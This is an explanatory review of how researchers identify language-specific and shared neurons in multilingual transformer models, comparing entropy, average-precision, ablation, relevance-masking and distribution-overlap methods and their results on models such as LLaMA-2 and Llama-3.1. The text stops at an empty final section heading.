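# How neurons mix languages, scripts and modalities in multilingual and multimodal models

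## How researchers decide that a neuron belongs to a language

A language model trained on many languages has one set of neurons for all of them, and many models that take images as well as text pass both through shared layers. Some neurons in these models are active mostly on one language, while others respond to several languages, or to both a word and a picture of the thing it names. Which neurons do what affects whether researchers can change a model's French, for example, without damaging its Spanish.

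Most of these models are transformers, networks that represent each word or piece of a word as a vector (a list of numbers) and update the vectors layer by layer. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. A neuron here is one element of the hidden layer in a feed-forward block. In the simplest case, its activation is a weighted sum of its inputs, passed through a nonlinear step called the activation function.

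A language-selective neuron is one whose activity differs strongly between languages, and most papers call it "language-specific". Researchers who look for such neurons all run text in several languages through a model, record what each neuron does, turn that record into a score, and keep the neurons that pass a cutoff. Methods differ in what they record, what they compare it with and where they set the cutoff, and two methods run on the same model can return lists that share only 15% of their combined members.

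### Entropy of activation probabilities

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the score that most later papers either use or argue with: language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They call a neuron active on a token (a word or a piece of one) when its value after the activation function is above zero. The activation probability pₖ is then the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron is active, which they estimated from 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. Divide each pₖ by the sum over all the languages and the results, p′ₖ, add up to one. LAPE is the entropy of those shares:

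LAPE = −Σₖ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

The score is near zero when one language has almost all of the share. It reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of languages, when the neuron is equally active in all of them. With four languages that maximum is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats (the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Four invented neurons show how the score behaves:

| Invented neuron | English | French | Chinese | Japanese | LAPE |
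|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Chinese and Japanese | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Rarely active | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.40 |
| All but English | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.22 |

The Chinese neuron's probabilities sum to 0.67, so Chinese's share is 0.60/0.67, or about 0.90, and the entropy is low. The neuron whose activity is split between Chinese and Japanese has almost twice the entropy.

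The rarely active neuron has the lowest score in the table, even though it is inactive on 97% of Chinese tokens, because normalization removes information about how active a neuron is overall. Tang and colleagues therefore add a threshold, the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. A neuron remains a candidate only if its activation probability exceeds the threshold in at least one language, and it counts as specific to every language in which it does. In LLaMA-2 70B the threshold was 0.515. The Chinese neuron would pass, the rarely active one would be excluded, and the Chinese-Japanese one, at 0.50 in both languages, would fall just short.

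LAPE then keeps the lowest-scoring neurons among those that pass, up to 1% of all neurons in the model. This cutoff sets the number of language-specific neurons in advance. LLaMA-2 70B has 2.29 million neurons and yielded about 23,000 language-specific ones. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) applied LAPE to Llama-3.1-8B and to Aya-23-8B, which was explicitly trained for many languages, and got 4,587 neurons from each. That count is 1% of the roughly 458,000 neurons in each model, so it gives no information about either one. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varied the cutoff from 1% to 5%, which multiplies the count by five without changing the model.

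The choice of languages matters just as much. Without Japanese in the comparison, the Chinese-Japanese neuron has probabilities of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.50. Its LAPE falls from 0.86 (out of a possible 1.39) to 0.32 (out of a possible 1.10), and it looks like a Chinese neuron. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method's results depend on which languages are included.

A neuron can also be called "language-specific" when several languages share it. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that such a neuron counts as specific to each of those languages if its entropy is low enough. This overlap is common in Tang and colleagues' lists for seven languages in LLaMA-2 70B, which contain about 34,500 entries for some 23,000 neurons, an average of 1.5 languages per neuron.

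Tang and colleagues used ablation to test whether the score picks out neurons that matter. They set the selected neurons to zero in LLaMA-2 7B and measured perplexity (how badly the model predicts a text) in every language. Perplexity rose mostly in the language whose neurons they had removed. They ran the same test on other selection methods. When they replaced activation probabilities with mean activation values, removing one language's neurons also hurt others, as when removing Indonesian neurons hurt Spanish. Selecting every neuron active on more than 95% of a language's tokens produced no clear language pattern, and neither did tracking which weights change during training on a single language.

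Tang and colleagues identified only 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, compared with roughly 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages. They guessed that the dominant language of the training data needs fewer dedicated neurons. Results from later methods suggest other explanations, and English is a good test of what each score can detect.

### Neurons as language detectors

Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, treated each neuron as a crude classifier. They took 500 texts in each of six languages, averaged the neuron's output over the tokens of each text, and tested how well that average separates the target language from the rest. They scored this with average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve when all 3,000 texts are ranked by the neuron's average output. The score is 1 if the 500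 target texts all come first, about 0.17 (the proportion of target texts) if the neuron's output is unrelated to language, and about 0.09 if the target texts all come last.

They keep the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron that is reliably inactive on German text identifies German as well as one that is active on it. The "all but English" neuron in the table above is an example: LAPE ranks it as nearly unselective, while average precision would place it among the bottom neurons for English. The bottom neurons also affect what a model writes. In the 1.7-billion-parameter version of the multilingual model BLOOM, setting only the top neurons for Chinese to their typical values on Chinese text produced Chinese in 1% of generations, while doing the same with only the bottom neurons produced it in 89%.

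The method's weak point is its fixed cutoff of 1,000 neurons from each end of the ranking, which gives every language 2,000 neurons regardless of how many it actually has. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) criticizes the method for leaving unclear how many neurons to take from each end. It replaces average precision with a correlation ratio, which measures how much of the variation in a neuron's activity the language label accounts for.

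Percentages from this work cannot be compared directly with those from LAPE either, because the two count different things as neurons. Kojima and colleagues count 1.36 million neurons in Llama-2 7B, while Tang and colleagues count about 352,000. The larger count matches the total outputs of all the attention and feed-forward matrices in the model, so many of these "neurons" lie outside the feed-forward hidden layer.

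### Importance for every document

A neuron can be active often and still contribute little, if the weights that carry its value onward are small. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measured contribution directly. For a document c, the importance of neuron N is the length of the change in its layer's output when they remove N:

Imp(N | c) = ‖output without N − output with N‖

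A neuron counts as belonging to a language if its importance exceeds a fixed threshold on every document in that language's corpus. The corpora ranged from 20,000 documents each for Chinese, Spanish and Russian to 180,000 for English.

Zhao and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any row or column of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in the feed-forward block. Removing neurons one at a time to measure their importance would take far too long. But removing a feed-forward neuron subtracts exactly its value times its output weights from the block's output, so one matrix product gives the importance of every neuron in the block. This is why the method is called parallel language-specific neuron detection. For the attention weights that compute queries and keys, they approximate importance by the change in the attention pattern.

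Removing a selected 0.13% or so of neurons cut the chat model Vicuna's average summarization score across four languages from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Removing the same number of neurons at random did not change the scores.

That shows the neurons are necessary for the language, but not that they are specific to it. The selection rule doesn't compare languages, so a neuron that matters for every French document may matter just as much for every English one. The layer-by-layer tests suggest that this happens. Removing the selected neurons from Vicuna's early layers lowered reading comprehension scores by a point or less in English and about 8 points in other languages, as one would hope if the neurons were language-specific. Removing them from the middle layers lowered scores by about 16 points in English and 15 elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues take the English loss as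 a sign that the model works in English in those layers. A simpler explanation is that the method selected neurons that are necessary for every language.

As a check, one study spared the neurons common to all the languages, about 0.02% of the total. Mistral's accuracy on non-English maths problems barely changed, from 18.3 to 18.7. But the test never altered the attention neurons in the middle layers, so it does not establish what those neurons do.

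### Specific, related and general

LAPE classifies neurons as either language-specific or not. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) noticed that many neurons are highly active in several languages but not all, and fit neither category well, so they changed the score and added a count.

The new score subtracts a bonus for activity:

score = LAPE − λ · maxₖ pₖ

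where maxₖ pₖ is the neuron's highest activation probability in any language. They choose the weight λ automatically, so that neurons active in every language stay out of the selected set. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* reproduced the procedure on Llama-3.1-8B and arrived at a λ of 0.341. With that value the Chinese neuron in the table scores 0.24 and the rarely active one 0.39, which reverses their order under plain LAPE.

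As before, Zhang and colleagues keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores. They then count the languages in which each neuron's activation probability is in the top 5% of all the probabilities in the model. They call a neuron language-specific if it reaches the top 5% in only one language, language-related if it does so in more than one but not all, and general if it does so in all of them.

They also replaced Wikipedia with worked answers to maths problems in ten languages, because they wanted to study reasoning. When they switched to a second set of maths problems, 81% of the language-specific neurons and 92% of the language-related ones stayed the same. After further training to bring the model's non-English answers closer to its English ones, the figures were 96% and 92%. Since both data sets are maths, this is a mild test of whether the lists of neurons depend on subject matter.

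English again had fewer neurons than the other languages, with 46 specific and 603 related neurons against averages of 613 and 2,006. Disabling the English neurons had almost no effect on English. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that English serves as a pivot, so it shares its neurons with nearly every other language and the method classifies them as general.

### Relevance and masking

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, reject activity altogether as evidence that a neuron is specific to a language. They want "specific" to mean that the model needs the neuron for that language, and a neuron that responds to Vietnamese may not be needed for Vietnamese.

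Le and Li use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the model's score for a prediction backward through the network and divides it at each layer among the components that produced it, keeping the total constant. This gives each neuron a relevance value for each text. For every neuron and language, they compute the kurtosis of those values, which is high when most values are close to the average and a few are very far from it. They pick neurons whose kurtosis is high for the target language and low for the others, set them to zero, and check which language the model handles worse.

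Kurtosis is a strange choice here because it does not depend on the average. A neuron with large, steady relevance on every Vietnamese text gets a low value, while one that matters enormously on only a handful of texts gets a high one. Zhao and colleagues' rule favors nearly the opposite kind of neuron, since it requires importance on every document. However, Le and Li present kurtosis only as a way to find candidates and rely on masking to decide which ones belong to the language.

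LangSpec-F1 measures how strongly and selectively masking a set of neurons harms the target language. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the target language's drop in score divided by the sum of that drop and the largest drop in any other language. Recall is the target language's drop divided by its original score. In LLaMA-2 7B, masking the Vietnamese neurons lowered the Vietnamese reading comprehension score from 0.372 to 0.223, while English fell by 0.106 on its own benchmark and Chinese by 0.065 on another. Precision is therefore 0.149/(0.149 + 0.106) = 0.58, recall is 0.149/0.372 = 0.40, and LangSpec-F1 is 0.47. Masking the same number of random neurons scored 0.06, and masking the set selected by LAPE scored zero.

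This is the method's best result on these benchmarks, but it overstates how specific the neurons are to Vietnamese. All three benchmarks offer four answers per question, so guessing scores 0.25 on average. Masking the "Vietnamese" neurons removed all of the model's Vietnamese ability above that level, but also about half of its English and two thirds of its Chinese. The other sets do worse. Masking the English set (LangSpec-F1 of 0.33) reduced Vietnamese ability nearly as much as English. The Chinese set scored 0.08, below the 0.15 of random masking, and masking it hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese. Le and Li write that CRANE beats both baselines in every setting, but their own table contradicts this.

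Results also depend on the task. On open-ended questions, which another language model graded, the Chinese set scored 0.46 and the Vietnamese set 0.13, whereas the Vietnamese set scored higher on multiple choice. Le and Li then masked the same neurons in the chat version of the model. On multiple choice, the Vietnamese set kept most of its effect (0.43), but the English and Chinese sets lost most of theirs.

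Disabling the neurons that CRANE finds causes damage, whereas disabling LAPE's sets in this experiment did not. Damage confined to one language is harder to find.

### Comparing whole distributions

The most recent method, from September 2026, again measures activity but no longer uses zero as the threshold for counting a neuron as active. That threshold comes from older networks whose activation function, ReLU, turns every negative input into zero, so a neuron was active only when its output was above zero. Many current models instead use SiLU, which turns negative inputs into small negative numbers that can vary by language.

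A score built on the share of positive values misses at least three kinds of neuron. Some are positive in every language but much larger in one. Some are negative in every language but by a different amount in one. Others are positive in every language except one, like the "all but English" neuron in the table. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* finds examples of all three. In the three models examined, 63% to 72% of the English neurons have a negative average on English text. For the other six languages, no more than 9% of a language's neurons have a negative average on text in that language.

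To catch them, the method compares the full distribution of a neuron's values in each pair of languages. If fₖ is the density of its values v on text in language k, the overlap coefficient for languages k and m is the area that the two curves share:

S(k, m) = ∫ min(fₖ(v), fₘ(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 when the distributions are identical and 0 when they are completely separate. In practice, the distributions are 400-bin histograms built from 100,000 Wikipedia tokens in each of seven languages.

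A clustering rule then splits the seven languages into two groups so that the highest overlap between any language in one group and any language in the other is as small as possible. For example, if Chinese and Japanese overlap at 0.8 and neither overlaps any other language by more than 0.2, splitting off Chinese alone leaves a highest overlap of 0.8 between the groups. Splitting off both leaves at most 0.2, so the two stay together. If the highest overlap between the final groups is below a cutoff, the rule selects the neuron and labels it by the smaller group, as a single-language neuron if that group has one member and a multi-language neuron if it has more.

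With the cutoff at the lowest 1% of overlaps, which was 0.40 in Llama-3.1-8B, the method found 2,972 single-language and 654 multi-language neurons. By convention, it names a neuron after the smaller group of languages, so a neuron that is on for six languages and off for English is called an "English" neuron, though one could equally call it a detector of the other six.

The test of these neurons is mean-patching. Instead of setting a neuron to zero, one replaces its value with its average on the other languages. Damage is the rise in negative log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and the selectivity of a method is

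selectivity = Σ_A (average damage to the languages in A) / Σ_A (average damage to the languages outside A)

where A runs over the target groups and, in each term, the patched neurons are those assigned to A. A selectivity of 1 means that the target languages suffer no more than the rest.

In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the single-language neurons did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to their own language as patching LAPE's, measured on held-out Wikipedia text, and 5.4 times as much on FLORES, a collection of translated sentences. Patching 188 English neurons raised the negative log-likelihood of English text by 1.47, which multiplies perplexity by more than four, while patching LAPE's 61 English neurons raised the negative log-likelihood by 0.004. Patching a language's neurons also lowered reading comprehension accuracy in that language by 4.9 points on average, compared with 2.8 for LAPE's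 larger sets, and left accuracy in other languages unchanged.

This casts doubt on the earlier explanations of why English seemed to lack neurons of its own. English does have such neurons, in the sense that replacing their values ruins the model's English and little else. Two of the older scores missed them because of where their cutoffs were set.

It is less clear how much of the 4.9-fold advantage per neuron comes from better selection, because mean-patching favors the method. English neurons are close to zero on English text, so setting them to zero barely changes them, and doing so raised the negative log-likelihood of English by only 0.011. When the advantage is recalculated from the per-language figures with zeroing instead of mean-patching, it remains but drops to about 2.4-fold, and LAPE's sets, which are 50% larger, do slightly more damage in total. With mean-patching but without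 English, the advantage is about 3.6-fold.

Mean-patching moves each selected neuron far from its usual value, but the size of that shift does not by itself explain the damage. In a control, moving random neurons by the same number of standard deviations did about 1% as much damage, spread evenly over the languages.

All the methods that build on LAPE also implicitly choose which value counts as a neuron's activation. In a gated feed-forward block, two linear maps, gate and up, take the same input. The gate's output goes through SiLU and is multiplied by the up map's output, and only the product reaches the rest of the model. LAPE and the three-way score use only the gate value. It is positive about a quarter of the time, and this frequency varies enough between languages for entropy to identify selective neurons. The product is positive half the time, to within 0.002 in every layer, because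 the sign of the up map's output is effectively random. Measuring the product would therefore give each language an activation probability near 0.5 and make every neuron look equally unselective.

The table gives mean selectivity on Wikipedia text for Llama-3.1-8B, with the language-specific class standing in for the three-way score:

| Neurons selected at | Neurons patched at | LAPE | Three-way score | Distribution-aware |
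|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate | gate | 22.8 | 126.0 | 273.7 |
| product | gate | 4.5 | 13.3 | 193.9 |
| product | product | 3.9 | 9.9 | 97.2 |

Moving the selection to the product reduces the selectivity of the older scores by 80% to 90% and that of the distribution-aware method by 29%. The last row shows an additional drop because averages at the product differ about a quarter as much between languages, so patching there changes less.

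The new method was compared only with LAPE and the three-way score, not with average precision. Kojima and colleagues had already used average precision in 2024 to find neurons that go negative for a language, by selecting the 1,000 neurons with the lowest scores. It is therefore unknown how many of the "invisible" English neurons their method would have found.

### How far the methods pick the same neurons

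LAPE and the distribution-aware method agree only partly on which neurons belong to a language. On Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE selects 4,587 neurons and the distribution-aware method selects 2,972 single-language ones, with 989 in common. Random lists of those sizes would share about 30, but the overlap still leaves out two thirds of the shorter list and nearly four fifths of the longer one. The overlap is similar on the smaller SmolLM3-3B, where the methods select 3,962 and 2,254 neurons respectively, with 749 in common.

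Part of the gap arises because LAPE includes neurons that two languages share, while the newer, distribution-aware method classifies them separately. When each group is patched separately, the 989 neurons that both methods choose have a mean selectivity of 203 on Wikipedia text, compared with 75 for those that only the distribution-aware method chooses and 5 for the 3,598 that only LAPE chooses. The intersection is therefore a good choice for anyone who wants a short list of reliable language neurons.

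The choice of method matters more than the details within it. Replacing the overlap coefficient with another measure that compares the shapes of distributions, such as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, selects almost the same neurons, and the two lists share 92% to 99% of their combined entries. With measures that also reward the size of a difference, the shared portion falls to 47% to 58%, and the selected neurons are less selective.

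The methods agree more on where the neurons are. LAPE, average precision, the three-way score and the distribution-aware method all find them concentrated in the first and last layers. The exception is Zhao and colleagues' parallel detection, which finds roughly the same number in each layer's feed-forward block. This is expected from a rule that keeps any neuron a language needs, even if other languages use it too.

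The choice of method also affects how much sharing between languages a study reports. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found that LAPE's lists for different languages overlap far less than those of a baseline selection method. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distribution-aware method places 93% of the Chinese neurons in multi-language groups, mostly with Japanese, and assigns only 27 to Chinese alone, while LAPE assigns 715 neurons to Chinese in the same model.

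## How languages divide and share neurons

The number of neurons identified as language-selective varies by language, and English has the fewest in every column of the table below. The LLaMA-2 and BLOOM counts come from Tang and colleagues, and the Llama-3.1 counts come from *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*. In the last column, the number before the plus sign is the count of neurons that belong to one language alone, and the number after it is the count of neurons that the language shares with one or two others.

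| Language | LLaMA-2 70B, LAPE | BLOOM 7B, LAPE | Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE | Llama-3.1-8B, distribution-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 836 | 445 | 61 | 188 + 76 |
| Chinese | 5,153 | 653 | 715 | 27 + 376 |
| French | 6,082 | 680 | 822 | 780 + 198 |
| Spanish | 6,154 | 918 | 619 | 616 + 220 |
| Vietnamese | 4,980 | 551 | 442 | 199 + 148 |
| Indonesian | 6,106 | 2,823 | 1,057 | 915 + 84 |
| Japanese | 5,216 | not in training data | 871 | 247 + 371 |

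### Why English has so few

Tang and colleagues guess that a dominant language needs few neurons of its own. This fits LLaMA-2, where English makes up 89.7% of the pretraining text and none of the other six languages reaches 0.2%. BLOOM allows a rough check, because only 34% of its text is English. In BLOOM, English has slightly fewer language-specific neurons than Vietnamese, and Indonesian, with 1.4% of the text, has by far the most. But the relation is loose, since Vietnamese, with 3% of the text, has fewer such neurons than Chinese, with 18%.

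*Language Arithmetics* applied LAPE to 21 languages in four newer models. English had the fewest neurons in each model, between 32 and 61, and Tibetan had the most, between 1,107 and 1,636. Having more neurons for a language doesn't mean a model is better at it. On a reading comprehension test where guessing gives 25%, Llama-3.1-8B answered 85% of questions correctly in English and 32% in Tibetan. Loosening the cutoff from the lowest-scoring 1% of neurons to the lowest 5% increased the count for Maltese from 617 to 5,043, but for English only from 61 to 151.

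Under Zhang and colleagues' pivot hypothesis, the missing English neurons are among the general ones, so disabling the general neurons should hurt English badly. Zhang and colleagues disabled these neurons, together with all of English's own neurons, in a maths model built on Mistral 7B. English accuracy fell by 12 points, the smallest loss among the ten languages, while Japanese accuracy fell by 24. English may be more robust, but this result does not support the pivot hypothesis.

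The sign of the activations explains more, since most English neurons have a negative average activation on English text, so LAPE misses them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English neurons are close to zero on English, averaging 0.05, but active on the other languages, averaging 0.69. French neurons show the usual pattern, averaging 1.13 on French and −0.03 on other languages.

Counting these neurons narrows the gap but doesn't close it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English list grows from about a seventh of the length of the next shortest list to about three quarters, and it remains the shortest in all three models for which the method's counts by language are available. A modified version of Tang and colleagues' guess may therefore still be right. In a model trained mostly on English, English could be the default state, with neurons that switch on when the input is not English. Nobody has tested this directly.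 A good test would be to train the same architecture with a different dominant language and see whether that language's neurons turn negative.

### Overlap between related languages

Tang and colleagues found that about 25% of the Chinese and Japanese neurons overlap, and that disabling one language's neurons also made the model worse at the other language. Chinese shares 93% of its neurons in Llama-3.1-8B when measured by the distribution-aware method, compared with 60% for Japanese, 26% for Spanish, 20% for French and 8% for Indonesian.

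The 25% and 93% figures come from different models and methods, and the newer one includes sharing with any language, so the jump is not a trend over time. Of the 403 Chinese neurons, 232 (58%) are shared only with Japanese, and these make up 38% of the Japanese list. Another 78 are shared by Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese.

Interventions confirm that the shared neurons matter. Mean-patching the 27 neurons assigned to Chinese alone raised the negative log-likelihood of Chinese text by 0.009, while mean-patching the 232 Chinese-Japanese neurons raised it by 1.24 and that of Japanese text by 0.92. French and Spanish depend more on their separate neurons. Only 129 neurons are assigned to the pair, about 13% of the French list and 15% of the Spanish one, and patching the neurons assigned to just one of the two languages substantially impairs the model on that language.

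As with LAPE, these proportions depend on which languages are included. In Indonesian, 92% of the neurons are exclusive to the language, but the sample contains no close relative, and adding Malay would very likely change that figure.

*Language Arithmetics*, which covers 21 languages, found that closely related languages share many neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Swedish and Danish have 290 in common. By the paper's own counts, that is 69% of the neurons it lists for Swedish and 67% of those for Danish, although its text gives 76% and 75%. Dutch and Afrikaans share 250, which is 69% of the Dutch neurons and 55% of the Afrikaans ones.

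The same paper reports that languages in non-Latin scripts have more neurons and overlap less with other languages. Tibetan, Hindi and Chinese fit this pattern, but Arabic (400 neurons) and Russian (394) have fewer neurons than Swedish, Norwegian, Turkish and Maltese, which all use the Latin script. Most of the closely related languages in these samples also share a script, so overlap counts alone cannot separate the effect of language family from that of script.

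Training data also seems to affect which languages share neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B and SmolLM3-3B, English shares neurons most often with French and Spanish. In Qwen3-4B, a Chinese-developed model, it shares them most often with Chinese. English also shares more of its neurons with other languages in Qwen3-4B (64%) than in Llama-3.1-8B (29%). *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* attributes this to the amount of Chinese in Qwen's training data. That is plausible, since English and Chinese belong to different language families and use different scripts.

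Tang and colleagues also reported that larger models have more neurons that serve a single language. They based this on how perplexity changed when they disabled neurons, but their neuron counts don't support it. On average, each selected neuron is listed under about 1.4 languages in LLaMA-2 7B and about 1.5 in the 70B version.

### Which layers hold them

In LLaMA-2 70B, language-selective neurons are concentrated near both ends of the network. The second of its 80 layers has about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 have around 100 each, and each of the last four has more than 1,000. Tang and colleagues compared these counts with the similarity between the model's internal representations of sentences and their translations. Similarity rises quickly in the early layers, peaks, and then falls towards the output, so it is roughly highest where language-selective neurons are fewest. They concluded that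 early neurons help to map each language into a common representation and late neurons help to map that representation back into words.

*Language Arithmetics* found no such early peak. In its four models, most of the neurons are in the later layers, and in Llama-3.1-8B the count peaks at layers 27 and 28. The two studies differ in models, languages and texts, but per-layer counts from several runs make it possible to separate the effects of these differences. The table gives the percentage of neurons at each end of the network. For LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, it counts a neuron once for every language it belongs to.

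| Model | Method | First five layers | Last eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B (32 layers) | LAPE | 27% | 40% |
| SmolLM3-3B (36 layers) | LAPE | 12% | 59% |
| BLOOM 7B (30 layers) | LAPE | 0% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | LAPE | 4% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) | Distribution-aware | 5% | 80% |

Most of the difference comes from the model. The LLaMA-2 and Llama-3.1 runs with LAPE used the same seven languages and the same kind of text, Wikipedia, yet the early peak is 27% in LLaMA-2 and only 4% in Llama-3.1. The language set seems to have little effect, because Llama-3.1-8B peaks at the same two layers whether LAPE compares seven languages on Wikipedia or 21 on web text. Changing the method within Llama-3.1-8B identifies neurons closer to the output but produces no early peak.

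It is less clear which property of the model is responsible. *Language Arithmetics* suggests architecture or the composition of the training data. The proportion of English is unlikely to be the explanation, since both LLaMA-2 and Llama-3.1 were pretrained on overwhelmingly English data, with only about 5% non-English in Llama-3.1's case. The model's age doesn't explain it either, because BLOOM is older than LLaMA-2 and has almost no early neurons. The two Llama models also differ in vocabulary and amount of training data, but none of these studies varies one of these factors while holding the rest fixed.

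For English, the result does depend on the method. In *NeuronMoE*, Li and Yanaka (2026) used average precision on Llama-3.2-3B, counting both attention outputs and feed-forward neurons, and found peaks in language-specific neurons at both ends of the network. The early peak is almost entirely English. The first two of the model's 28 layers contain 395 of the 974 English neurons, but only 27 of 965 for Greek, 13 of 990 for Turkish and 11 of 993 for Hungarian. LAPE could hardly have shown such a peak in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, because it assigns only 61 neurons to English in the whole network.

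The last layer also differs from the ones just before it. In Zhang and colleagues' maths model, neurons specific to one language peak late in the network and then decline at the final layer, where neurons shared by several or all languages increase. They therefore split the usual last stage of processing into a transformation towards the output language and a later step in which the model picks words from a vocabulary common to all languages. Llama-3.1-8B shows a similar pattern under the distribution-aware method, with the share of language neurons that belong to more than one language rising from 8% three layers before the end to 43% in the last layer.

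### Shared neurons for grammar

The work described so far starts with neurons that distinguish between languages. Other studies start with a grammatical property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, and test whether the same neurons represent it in different languages.

*Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022) did this for 43 languages and 14 grammatical categories. It studied multilingual BERT and two sizes of XLM-R, which are multilingual encoders, models that produce a vector for each word in a sentence. A "neuron" in this paper is one element of the last layer's vector, which has 768 elements in multilingual BERT, so it is part of the layer's output and not a feed-forward neuron.

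For each language and category, they trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the category from the vector. They trained it on random subsets of the vector's elements so that they could measure how informative any given subset was. They then built a list of the 50 most informative elements by repeatedly adding the one that most improved prediction. No dictionary word appeared in both the training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorizing words.

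On average, about 20% of the 50 elements were the same for two languages. Two random lists of 50 from 768 would share 6.5%. The average conceals large differences between categories, as the proportion of language pairs with statistically significant overlap shows:

| Category | Language pairs | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
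| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Mood | 105 | 0% | 7% | 5% |

Stańczak and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that overlap tends to be lower for categories with more possible values. Grammatical number usually has two, while case can have many, which differ between languages. But languages with more values for number did not overlap less. Overlap was also higher between languages of the same branch, such as the Baltic languages.

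A probe finds information that is present in a model, whether or not the model uses it. Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore changed neurons and watched what happened to subject-verb agreement. Take a sentence that begins "The doctor near the cars" and needs the verb "observes". Let y be the probability of the wrong form divided by that of the right one:

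y = p(observe) / p(observes)

They then replaced one neuron's activation with the value it has when the subject is "The doctors", left the sentence and all other neurons as they were, and measured the relative change:

effect = (y after replacement / y before) − 1, averaged over sentences

If y rises from 0.10 to 0.15, the effect is 0.5, and the neuron carries information about grammatical number that the model uses to choose the verb. Mueller and colleagues compared the 30 neurons with the largest effects across English, French, German, Dutch and Finnish. They too defined a neuron as an element of a layer's output vector, but they took neurons from every layer.

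In XGLM, a multilingual model that generates text from left to right, the overlap between languages was significant for every sentence structure tested. In multilingual BERT, it was significant only for some structures in which other words separate subject and verb. In English, the neurons hardly overlapped with those that mattered for frequent two-word phrases or plausible noun-adjective combinations, so they were not just responding to common word pairs.

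The multilingual BERT result is compatible with that of Stańczak and colleagues, who found significant overlap for number in 40% of language pairs in the same model, because the two experiments measure different things. Two languages can share elements from which a classifier can predict number in the last layer, even if different neurons have the most influence on the verb. Mueller and colleagues also found that agreement in multilingual BERT depends on the same layers across languages, but not on the same neurons. Most later work studies text-generating models, for which XGLM is the better guide. The causal evidence from XGLM favors sharing, but it covers only one construction in a handful of mostly related European languages.

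Researchers have also studied whether languages share the neurons that store facts, such as which city is a country's capital. Tang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Yuheng Chen and others that reports "language-independent knowledge neurons", which store a fact for more than one language. LAPE would not detect such neurons.

### How training changes the sharing

Stańczak and colleagues found that the more pretraining data a language has, the more its grammatical elements overlap with those of other languages. They also argue that larger models share less because they have room for separate solutions and don't have to reuse what they learn. Average overlap did fall from XLM-R base to XLM-R large, but the proportion of language pairs with significant overlap rose from 51% to 74% for grammatical number and from 27% to 70% for part of speech. Part of that rise may be statistical, since the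 larger model's longer vectors make chance overlap lower. The effect of size remains unsettled because only two sizes were compared.

Li and Yanaka studied where language-specific neurons appear when a model learns a new language. They froze Llama-3.2-3B, added new blocks called experts to its layers, and trained the experts on 2 billion tokens of text in the new language. After training on Greek, one expert in the last layer had 405 neurons that identified Greek with an average precision of at least 0.9, and one in the first layer had 61. Most middle layers had fewer than ten.

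Li and Yanaka take this as a sign that languages independently develop the same layout, with specialized neurons at both ends of the model. Their design favored that result, because they had used earlier neuron counts to decide how many experts each layer should get, giving the first layer six and most middle layers one. Density is a fairer measure than the totals, and it shows the same pattern. Greek neurons made up 2.1% of the best expert in the last layer, but no more than 0.4% of any block in layers 16 to 23.

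Zhang and colleagues measured how much languages shared neurons before and after alignment training, which here means bringing a model's answers in other languages closer to its English ones. For each maths question, the model wrote several answers in another language, such as Thai. A translation model then estimated how probable each answer was as a translation of the model's English answer. The researchers used these estimates to train the model on 10,000 pairs of answers per language, teaching it to prefer the answer with the higher estimate in each pair.

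Afterwards, 486 fewer neurons were highly active in exactly one of the ten languages, and 236 fewer in exactly two. The counts rose for every larger number of languages, by 1,158 in total for three to nine languages and by 971 for all ten.

The change also occurred in languages left out of the training. When Zhang and colleagues aligned only Chinese and German with English, those two lost 37 language-specific neurons and gained 232 shared ones on average, while the other languages lost 36 and gained 205. Accuracy on maths problems rose from 59.6% to 64.0% in Chinese and from 61.2% to 66.8% in German. It rose more in French and Russian, by about 12 points each, although neither was included in the training.

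Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the newly shared neurons transfer the improvement to the other languages. The averages are consistent with this but do not establish it, because the model also became better at maths in general, which could raise both accuracy and the number of active neurons in every language. A more direct test would be to disable only the newly shared neurons and check whether French and Russian lose their gains.

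## Script, token frequency and tokenization as rival explanations

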